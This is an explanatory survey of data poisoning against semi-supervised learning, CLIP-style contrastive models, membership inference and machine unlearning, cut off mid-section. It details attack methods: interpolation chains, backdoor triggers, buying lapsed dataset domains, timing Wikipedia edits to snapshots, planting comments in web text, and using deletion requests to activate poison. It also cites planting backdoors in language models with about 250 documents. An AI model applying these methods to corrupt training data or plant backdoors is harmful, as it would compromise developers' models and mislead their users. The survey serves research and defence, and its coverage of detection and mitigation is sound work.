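# Data poisoning of semi-supervised and contrastive learning, and its use against membership inference and machine unlearning

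## The training and deletion procedures that poisoning exploits

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make the resulting model behave as an attacker wants. The developer's own training run turns the planted examples into the unwanted behaviour, so the attacker does not have to alter the developer's code or the finished model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the earliest known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

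The risk of poisoning grew once developers stopped choosing their training data by hand. Models that learn from unlabelled images, or from captioned pictures collected across the web, train on material from strangers, and very few planted examples can be enough to change what such a model does. Researchers have since found that poisoning can also improve or distort tests of whether a particular record was in a training set, and can make deleting data from a trained model slow, harmful or ineffective.

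### Three goals and a budget

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy. A spammer, for example, can send junk messages padded with many words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages learns to treat the words as signs of spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner stops using it. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) cites one such attack, in which changing 1% of the training set reduced a spam filter's accuracy to chance, a drop large enough to show up in ordinary accuracy checks.

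In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify a single input, such as classifying one particular photograph of a dog as "basketball", while every other photograph gets its usual label. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by inserting mislabelled copies of the photograph. Much of the research therefore concerns the harder case of clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a person inspecting them.

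A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image carrying the patch, which served as the trigger. This attack requires altering both the training data and, later, the input, because the patch must be added to the image being classified. Researchers usually measure both backdoors and targeted poisoning by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

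The poison budget is the number of examples the attacker controls. It should be given both as a count and as a share of the dataset, because the same share can mean very different amounts of work. Carlini's attacks on semi-supervised learning succeeded in many settings with 0.1% of the unlabelled data, which is 50 images in a dataset of 50,000. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted 3 image-caption pairs among 3 million, or 0.0001%, and made the model mislabel the chosen image as they intended in 40% of attempts. Poisoning 0.1% of that dataset would have required 3,000 pairs.

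For large language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data, so a developer cannot count on a bigger dataset to dilute the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trying to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, however, and in a separate experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

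### Four procedures and who can influence them

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It is attractive because labelling is expensive. Labelling ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost an estimated several million dollars. During training, the model assigns each unlabelled example a provisional label, called a pseudo-label, and then trains on it much as if a person had supplied it. Labels thus spread from the few labelled examples to the unlabelled ones. Anyone who can upload material to a site that the developer scrapes can influence the unlabelled pool. Careful human review of the pool would prevent this, but Carlini points out that it would also cancel the savings from using unlabelled data.

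Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a model that turns each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses pairs of matching items, such as an image and its caption or two altered versions of one image, and gives matching items similar embeddings and other items dissimilar ones. Developers then build a classifier on top of the embeddings, or compare an image's embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and pick the closest. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, made the image-and-caption version prominent. Anyone who publishes a captioned picture may contribute to such a model. A poisoner has less direct control than in ordinary classification, because planted pairs can move an image's embedding but someone else later decides which classes to compare it with.

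Membership inference uses some access to a trained model to test whether a given record was in its training set. It works because models tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than other examples. The simplest test measures the model's error on the record and classifies the record as a member if the error falls below a threshold. More elaborate tests use shadow models, which the tester trains for the same task with and without particular records to learn how the outputs differ. Membership alone can be sensitive information. For example, if the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Researchers often score these tests by the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of members correctly identified when only a set small share of non-members is misclassified as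 members. Ordinarily the tester only observes the model, but a tester who can also add training data can change how the model treats the record in question.

Machine unlearning takes a trained model, its training data and a forget set (the examples someone has asked to have removed), and should return a model that behaves as if those examples had never been used. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data achieves this by construction, but may take too much computation for a large model. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) separates exact methods, which retrain but limit how much data the retraining touches, from approximate ones, which adjust the existing model's parameters and accept some error. Outsiders can influence the process by supplying data or by requesting its removal, and often the same people do both.

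Differential privacy recurs in all of these settings, as a defence and as a benchmark. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

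When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, training is almost as likely to produce any given model with the record as without it. This limits both what a membership test can reveal and what one planted example can achieve. The protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. With $\delta = 0$, an attacker who adds $k$ records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 1.35 for 3 records and about 148 for 50. The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the training set. Differentially private training also tends to reduce accuracy, as NIST notes.

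### How an outsider's data gets in

Most early poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could place examples in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this and how much it would cost.

One of the two routes they found exploits the way researchers share image datasets. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains later lapse, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it, while the captions stay the same. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. $1,000 bought control of at least 0.01% of every dataset they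 priced and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

The researchers bought a few of these domains, returned only error messages, and over six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether controlling the images alone was enough, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. This changed the label of a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

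The other attack by Carlini and colleagues requires control of an article for only a few minutes. Many text datasets take Wikipedia from periodic snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the bad version even if a volunteer soon reverts it. From past edit records, they estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves and expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

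As a partial fix, the maintainers of six datasets now publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed. However, this check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

Neither route covers the ordinary web pages that supply most of the text for language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied public comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages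 that got that far passed the filters of an openly documented data pipeline. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that a given page brings poisoned text into the training set. To get 250 poisoned pages into the set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000, which is within reach of automated posting.

The risk is lower than that figure suggests. The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents contained gibberish and averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), while the planted comments were ordinary prose averaging 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting training text with a language model, which some developers now do, removes gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survive. They did not post anything on live sites, where defences against bots could lower the odds further.

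Poisoned data can also enter the training set and have little effect on the finished product. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.01% of the tokens were poison favouring one company over a rival. The outputs of their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company in 71.2% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, the figures fell to 54.6% and 51.3%.

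There is less evidence of real poisoning attempts than of opportunities for them. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs of the lapsed-domain trick and found none. The incidents that NIST lists mostly involve systems that kept learning from users after release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in under a day in 2016, and attackers submitted variants of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the whole family. More recent efforts plant bad data on the web. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes the Russian-linked Pravda Network, which has placed manipulated content in several language editions of Wikipedia, where AI developers may later collect it. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking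 website owners in January 2026 to serve faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. It was unclear at the time how many owners had joined and whether the faulty code would survive filtering.

### What the attacker knows and can ask for

Attacks differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture, and "black-box" for one who knows little or nothing and can only use the model as a customer would. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data resembling the training set. White-box results are useful mainly as a worst case.

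For poisoning, knowing the data often matters more than knowing the model, and information about the data can be easy to get. Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning assumes that the attacker has seen some of the labelled examples and knows the training method. Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker can search the dataset for suitable captions but cannot control how others later use the encoder. Anyone can run that search if the dataset's index is public. If developers publish their filtering tools, an attacker can also test poisoned examples against them in advance.

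Access to the finished model varies independently. Some services return a confidence score for every possible answer, which gives a membership test detailed information. Others return only the chosen label, so the tester has to infer the model's confidence from many queries. Someone who can query a model both before and after a deletion can also compare the two sets of answers, and the difference can reveal what was deleted.

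European law gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Regulators count this among the most frequently exercised data-protection rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). In *Hard to Forget* (2021), a cautious organisation responds to an erasure request by deleting the raw record, which is assumed to be straightforward, and then removing the record's influence from every model trained on it. An organisation that only deletes the raw record gives a poisoner no additional way to attack.

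A developer that honors deletion requests lets contributors change the model after training. An ordinary poisoner commits to the planted data before training, so the developer can test the result before releasing it. A contributor with a deletion right can wait until after those tests to activate the poison. In the basic scheme, described by Liu and colleagues, the attacker submits poison along with camouflage examples that cancel its effect, so the trained model passes inspection. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage. If the developer complies, the result is in effect an untested model trained on the clean data and the poison.

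An attacker can also use deletion requests to increase the computation that unlearning requires. Some unlearning methods have a certified removal guarantee, a proven limit on how far the updated model may differ from a retrained one. Poison can push the method past that limit sooner and force a full retraining. Checking that the records named in a request were in the training set does not stop either attack, because the poisoned records were in it. One proposed defence is to refuse suspicious requests, but this is hard to reconcile with the contributor's legal right to deletion.

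## Poisoning the unlabelled data of semi-supervised learning

An attacker who adds images to an unlabelled dataset cannot label them, but if they can predict the model's pseudo-labels, they can choose images that lead the model to a wrong label, or images that it labels correctly but learns a harmful rule from.

### The pseudo-label loop

Most of the experiments use MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, three training methods from 2019 and 2020. Each trains on the sum of two losses, one for errors on the labelled images and one for departures from the model's predictions on the unlabelled ones.

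FixMatch is the simplest of the three. For each unlabelled image, it makes a lightly altered copy, for example by flipping or cropping, and takes the class with the highest predicted probability as the pseudo-label. If that probability exceeds a threshold, FixMatch makes a heavily distorted copy of the same image and trains the model to give it the same label. Otherwise the image has no effect in that round. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, write the loss on a batch of unlabelled images $u_i$ in essentially this form:

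$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_i m_i \, H\big(\hat{y}_i, f(T_s(u_i))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T_s$ is the heavy distortion, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the pseudo-label from the lightly altered copy. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from a label. $m_i$ is 1 if the model's confidence passed the threshold and 0 otherwise.

UDA also uses heavy distortion and a threshold of 0.95, but it trains on a sharpened set of probabilities instead of a single label. MixMatch averages the model's predictions over several lightly altered copies of each example, then sharpens the average by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. MixMatch has no threshold, but training on the sharpened probabilities makes the model more confident, so repeated passes have much the same effect.

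In all three methods, the model first learns the labelled images, then becomes confident about unlabelled images that resemble them, trains on those, and moves on to images that resemble the new ones. Nothing in this loop checks the model's confident guesses against outside evidence. It still works well on clean data. FixMatch reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with only 40 labels for 50,000 training images. Researchers still build on FixMatch. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses its pseudo-labels to score training examples and decide which to keep.

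### A chain from one image to another

Carlini calls his 2021 attack interpolation consistency poisoning. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a dog, $x^*$, as a bird. Adding the photograph to the pool would achieve nothing, since the model would probably label it correctly. So the attacker picks a source image $x'$, a real bird from the labelled set, and plants a series of blends between the two:

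$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Each pixel of the blend is a weighted average of the corresponding pixels in the two pictures. The blend is the bird at $\alpha = 0$ and the dog at $\alpha = 1$, and blends with nearby values of $\alpha$ look almost identical.

The model learns to classify the bird image early because that image is labelled. A small change to an image usually changes a model's output only slightly, and training on distorted copies reinforces this, so the model also predicts "bird" for the next blend. Once it is confident enough, it trains on that prediction, which raises its confidence about the blend after that. Carlini recorded the predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data) of a FixMatch run. At first the model gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 10% for every planted image. After ten epochs it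 classified the source correctly, and around epoch 80 it gave the target the wrong label.

The attacker also has to decide where along the chain to place the blends. Carlini draws the values of $\alpha$ from the density $\rho(x) = 1.5 - x$, which puts images three times as densely around the source as around the target. The share that falls in the half nearer the source is

$$\int_0^{0.5} (1.5 - x)\,dx = 0.75 - 0.125 = 0.625.$$

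Of 50 poisoned images (0.1% of CIFAR-10), about 31 lie in the half nearer the source and 19 in the half nearer the target.

Carlini chose this density after trying eleven. The density $(1-x)^2$ leaves the target's end of the chain almost empty. With 50 images it failed in all eight attempts, because the label spread to about $\alpha = 0.9$ and stopped. The density $x$ crowds the images around the target. The label usually got stuck near the source, but whenever it passed $\alpha = 0.25$ it reached the target. Even spacing succeeded in four of eight attempts and $1.5 - x$ in seven, a difference that could easily be luck. With 250 images (0.5%), nine of the eleven densities succeeded at least seven times in eight, so the exact spacing seems to matter mainly when the attacker can add only a few images.

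Splitting the images among several chains from different sources always did worse than putting them all in one.

### How often the attack succeeds

Carlini ran the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN (604,388 pictures of house numbers) and STL-10, which has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images. STL-10 is the most realistic of the three because its unlabelled images come from a slightly different mix of sources than its labelled ones. A budget of 0.1% means 50 planted images for CIFAR-10, about 600 for SVHN and 100 for STL-10, and a budget of 0.5% means five times as many. The table gives the number of successes in eight attempts. UDA has no results on STL-10 because its developers had not shown that it worked there.

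| Dataset and method | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| STL-10, MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| STL-10, FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Attacks that poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled data succeeded 67% of the time on average, and those that poisoned 0.5% succeeded 91% of the time. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on other images. Earlier clean-label attacks on fully labelled data had to poison about 1% of the training set to make a model misclassify one image. Attacks on models trained on captioned images need to poison a far smaller share of the data than either of these.

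With only eight attempts per cell, five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%, so the averages deserve more weight than any single cell. Even the averages rest on fewer independent tests than they appear to, because Carlini used the same randomly chosen images throughout the table. Computing time limited the experiments, since one FixMatch run took 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10.

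To test how much the choice of images matters, Carlini trained another 1,600 FixMatch models, one for each pairing of 40 source images with 40 target images. These runs used half the unlabelled data, still with 0.1% poisoned (about 25 images), and a quarter of the usual training time. The attack succeeded in 51% of them. Success depended heavily on the label the attacker wanted and little on the target's true class. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat", and about 25% of the time when it was "horse".

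Success varied even more between individual pictures. Some sources could poison almost any target, while almost no source worked on certain targets. Carlini found no explanation for this and no way to identify a good source except by training models. An attacker targeting one particular photograph therefore can't rely on the average success rate.

An attacker who has not seen any of the labelled images can start the chain from any picture of a bird, but the result is unpredictable. The model still gives both ends of the chain the same label, but usually one that is neither "bird" nor "dog", because a blend in the middle looks enough like a third class to pass the confidence threshold and its label spreads in both directions. Carlini reduced the problem by linking the source to additional images, which made the model more likely to label the source correctly. This version succeeded in 17 of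 48 attempts with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and in 24 of 48 with 1% (500 images for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for SVHN). Every attempt made the model mislabel the target, so an attacker who only wants an error can succeed without seeing the labelled images.

The attack is easier when the attacker knows the model's starting point. Developers often continue training from an existing model. An attacker with a copy of that model can compute a slightly altered version of the target that the model already assigns to the attacker's chosen class, which makes the chain very short. This attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned.

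### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

The table's results add up to 67 successes in 72 attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate of the three methods, and 50 in 72 against MixMatch. Carlini argues that more accurate methods are generally more vulnerable, so waiting for better training methods will make the problem worse.

The main evidence is a comparison of seven methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the data). The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely worked on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini then trained the three newer methods with a smaller model and for less time, which lowered their accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and found that the attack's success rate rose and fell with accuracy. Carlini suggests that a better method extracts more information from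 unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones.

Carlini acknowledges that the attack may suit recent methods because most of the development work used them, but considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple. The handicapped runs help address this concern by comparing each method with a weaker version of itself. However, they also cut training time, and a label needs time to travel along the chain. Carlini attributes the lower success rate in the 1,600-model experiment to shorter training, which could also explain some of the drop in the handicapped runs, regardless of accuracy.

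The claim is also about methods, not individual models. Training the same method with more labels usually makes the model more accurate and often makes the attack harder, because the model has less to infer. On CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the number of successful attacks out of eight from five to one against MixMatch and from five to two against UDA, while the number against FixMatch stayed at seven. On SVHN, the extra labels made little difference to the attack's success against any of the three methods.

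Later work on backdoors gives the claim mixed support. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, planted 500 images in CIFAR-10 (1%) and attacked six methods, including the four older ones that had resisted Carlini's attack. With 4,000 labels, those four reached 87% to 91% accuracy, and the backdoor worked on 87% to 91% of test images. FixMatch was the most accurate method and the most vulnerable, with a backdoor success rate of 97%. But when they used a plain visible square as the trigger, the order reversed, with success rates of 22% against FixMatch and 60% against Pi-Model, the least accurate method. On SVHN there was no clear relationship between accuracy and vulnerability.

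These results do not refute Carlini's, because planting a backdoor is a different goal from changing the label of one photograph. They do suggest that a method's vulnerability depends on the attack as well as on the method's accuracy. A method that learns almost nothing from unlabelled data is hard to poison through that data, but among methods that work well, accuracy is a poor predictor of vulnerability.

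### Finding the poisoned images

Defences built for labelled data are poorly suited to semi-supervised learning. One common defence is to train the finished model further on trusted examples, but a developer who chose semi-supervised learning probably has few of those. Carlini judges that differentially private training helps only against attackers who insert fewer than about three to five examples.

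Images made by blending pixels are easy to detect because any three from the chain lie on a straight line in pixel space, where each pixel value is a coordinate. A simple random search found the poisoned images in under ten minutes on a GPU. A more general check groups images by pixel distance. It starts with every image in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until the smallest remaining gap exceeds a threshold. The blends are so alike that they end up in the same group, and removing the largest group stops the attack.

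An attacker can get around both checks by making the intermediate images with a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Carlini blended two such lists to produce pictures that do not look like double exposures and do not lie on a straight line in pixel space. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (500 images), this version succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. Grouping by pixel distance would fail if the attacker also shifted the images slightly or changed their colours.

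Carlini's stronger defence ignores what the images look like and examines how the model's predictions about them change during training. An ordinary unlabelled image gets its label through the influence of many others. A link in the chain depends almost entirely on its neighbours, so its prediction changes shortly after theirs do. To measure this, let $f_{\theta_k}(u)$ be the list of class probabilities that the model gives image $u$ after epoch $k$. The change over the next epoch is

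$$\partial f_{\theta_k}(u) = f_{\theta_{k+1}}(u) - f_{\theta_k}(u).$$

Let $\mu_i^{(a,b)}$ be the sequence of these changes for image $u_i$ between epochs $a$ and $b$. For a training run of $K$ epochs, Carlini defines

$$\text{Influence}(u_i, u_j) = \left\| \mu_i^{(0,K-2)} - \mu_j^{(1,K-1)} \right\|_2^2.$$

The formula compares the changes in one image's predictions with the changes in another's one epoch later. A low value means strong influence, because the second image's predictions closely followed the first's. The defender averages each image's values for its five closest neighbours by this measure and removes the images with unusually low averages.

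In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images (0.2%), the clean images scored about 0.02 on average, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The test separated the two groups perfectly for FixMatch and MixMatch on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In runs where the attack failed, the test still caught every poisoned image but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, about 50 images in CIFAR-10. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other photographs, which influence one another heavily. Losing a few of them did not measurably reduce accuracy.

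The developer has to train twice, once to find the poison and again without it. Carlini also expects a future attack to defeat the test. Such an attack might plant images that get their labels from many ordinary images instead of from one another. The most successful backdoors in semi-supervised learning do something similar.

### Backdoors planted without labels

A backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen, which is harder than changing the label the model gives to one photograph. BadNets relabelled the images that carried the trigger, but an attacker who supplies only unlabelled data can't do this. Yan, Li and colleagues (*DeHiB*, 2021) tried to get a similar result from unlabelled data. They added small, computed pixel changes, called adversarial perturbations, to their images so that the model would assign them the wanted label and then associate that label with the trigger.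 They reported that the attack was effective on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

DeHiB did not hold up well in a later test. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, ran its code against five semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned images (0.2%). An attacker who knew the labelled data succeeded on 11% to 36% of test images, depending on the method. Without that knowledge the rate was about 1%, and it stayed negligible even with 5,000 poisoned images (10%). The perturbations are delicate, and the distortions these methods apply during training destroy them. The poisoned images then get a variety of labels, so the model does not learn to link the trigger to any one class. Feng and Li had the same problem when they put their own trigger on 500 images from several classes. The success rate was 8.8%, about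 the same as random guessing.

The attacker can succeed by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. For example, to make the model classify any image with the trigger as a horse, they add the trigger to real photographs of horses. The model has learned what horses look like from its clean labelled data, so it labels these photographs correctly. But the photographs all contain the same simple pattern, which is easier to learn than the varied appearance of horses. As training continues, the model comes to rely on the pattern, and eventually treats it as a sign of a horse in any image.

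The trigger must survive the distortions too. Shejwalkar and colleagues used a faint, repeating grid over the whole image, so that some of it remains after cropping or masking. The attack succeeded on 81.5% to 96.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, with 100 images (0.2%) poisoned for four of the five methods and 50 (0.1%) for UDA. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 100 images gave success rates above 90% against the three methods tested. On SVHN and STL-10, with 0.2% poisoned, the rates ranged from about 50% to 97%. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

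These attackers needed to know which classes the model would use, but not its architecture or any of its training data. They also tried to build a backdoor from Carlini's chain by blending clean images with copies that carried a strong trigger. The backdoor performed poorly, probably because the trigger was too faint in many of the blends for the model to learn anything from them.

Connor and Emanuele put a conspicuous pattern in the four corners of 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) and trained FixMatch with 250 labels. The trigger alone succeeded on 73.7% of test images on average, although the rate varied widely between classes. Shejwalkar and colleagues had concluded that a trigger must span the entire image, after a pattern of small squares on 100 images had a success rate of only about 10% against FixMatch. The corner result suggests that a trigger can work without spanning the image, at least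 with more poisoned images and a better-placed pattern.

They could raise the rate to 93.6% by making the poisoned images moderately harder to recognise, since the model then relied more on the trigger. Strong changes made the attack fail, because the model no longer assigned most of the images to the class the attacker wanted. In one experiment, strongly altering 25 of the 500 images slightly improved the attack, but altering 125 ruined it.

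Feng and Li trained a separate network to produce a barely visible trigger for each image, rather than using a fixed pattern. Each trigger was chosen so that the image would push the model's parameters in the same direction as a typical image of the target class. They trained the network using a substitute model, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time when the substitute was trained on CIFAR-100 and the victim on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, poisoning 500 images (0.7%) gave success rates from 29% to 80%, depending on the method.

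All four attacks have results for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, but the numbers of labelled images differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Attack | Labelled images | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, re-run without the labelled data | 100 | 100 (0.2%) | about 1% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 100 | 100 (0.2%) | 88% |
| Connor and Emanuele, moderate changes | 250 | 500 (1%) | 94% |
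| Feng and Li | 4,000 | 500 (1%) | 97% |

Poisoning more of the data does not always strengthen an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues got their best results by poisoning 0.2% to 0.4% of the data. Larger amounts weakened the backdoor because some poisoned images received unintended labels. The other two successful attacks worked at 1%, so the limit seems to depend on the trigger and the training setup.

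### Defences against the backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried five existing defences against their grid, and none was reliable. The best of the methods for repairing a trained model reduced the attack's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 64%, but also lowered accuracy by about five points. Another defence, which looks for triggers in images submitted to the finished model, caught more than 90% of them for FixMatch on SVHN but failed in the other three combinations tested.

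None of these studies tried Carlini's training-dynamics test. Feng and Li showed that their attack evades a different filter, designed to find poisoned unlabelled images by their visible patterns, but this is little evidence that it would evade a test based on how predictions change. So no one has shown that a later attack defeats Carlini's test, or that the test catches a backdoor.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Horse photographs with a faint grid get their first labels from ordinary horse photographs, so they may not depend on one another as heavily as the links in a chain. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that a defence that looks for unusually fast-learned examples could not tell poisoned images from clean ones, because heavy distortion keeps the losses on both about equally high. However, Connor and Emanuele observed a tipping point in training at which the model rapidly became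 confident that nearly all the poisoned images belonged to the attacker's chosen class, including some it had confidently assigned to other classes. They suggest, but did not test, removing images whose pseudo-labels change that quickly. Carlini's test might also detect a group of images that switch together.

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that tries to prevent the model from learning the trigger, without identifying the poisoned images. It blurs the training images to weaken fine patterns such as the grid. Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, instead of which one it does. This makes the shortcut from trigger to label harder to learn, because the model has to rule out every other class. Later, it blends unlabelled images with labelled ones from various classes, so that the trigger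 appears alongside many different labels.

With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the combination cut the average success rate of the strongest attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%. Blurring accounted for much of this reduction, and by itself cut the grid's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 8.9%.

Wang and colleagues say the defence preserves accuracy, which is mostly true for the simpler datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, it lowered FixMatch's accuracy under the grid attack from 71.1% to 65.4%. All five attacks in their main comparison were older than the defence. The two strongest used fine, noise-like patterns, which blurring removes best, so an attacker who knows about the blurring might do better with a coarser trigger.

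Work on poisoning unlabelled images has extended to models that use no labels at all. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies systems that learn to group images by similarity. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the unlabelled images and has no other access to the training process.

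## Poisoning image-and-caption models with a handful of pairs

An attacker who posts a captioned picture on the web chooses both the picture and the caption, so they can write a wrong label directly. In semi-supervised learning, they would have to get the model to predict one. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about basketball, training moves the embeddings of the photograph and the caption closer together.

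### How captions train an image encoder

CLIP and similar models have an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so developers can compare a picture directly with a sentence. Training works through the data in batches of $N$ pairs. Within a batch, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give the loss in a form equivalent to

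$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. Training also adjusts the temperature $\tau$, and a small value exaggerates differences in similarity.

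For example, take a batch of two pairs with $\tau = 0.1$. One is a photograph of soup with the caption "a bowl of soup", and their similarity is 0.4. The other is the dog with the basketball caption. That pair starts at a similarity of 0.1, and so do the mismatched combinations. For the soup pair, both fractions equal $e^4/(e^4+e^1) \approx 0.95$. For the dog pair, both equal $e^1/(e^1+e^1) = 0.5$. The loss is therefore

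$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\,(2\ln 0.95 + 2\ln 0.5) \approx 0.37.$$

If training raises the dog pair's similarity to 0.4 and changes nothing else, all four fractions become 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. The formula doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. Real batches are much larger. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, each image is compared with its own caption and 1,023 others.

Developers use the trained encoders in two main ways. In zero-shot classification, the predicted class is the one whose written description $t_i$ best matches the image $x$:

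$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i \, \langle f(x), g(t_i) \rangle$$

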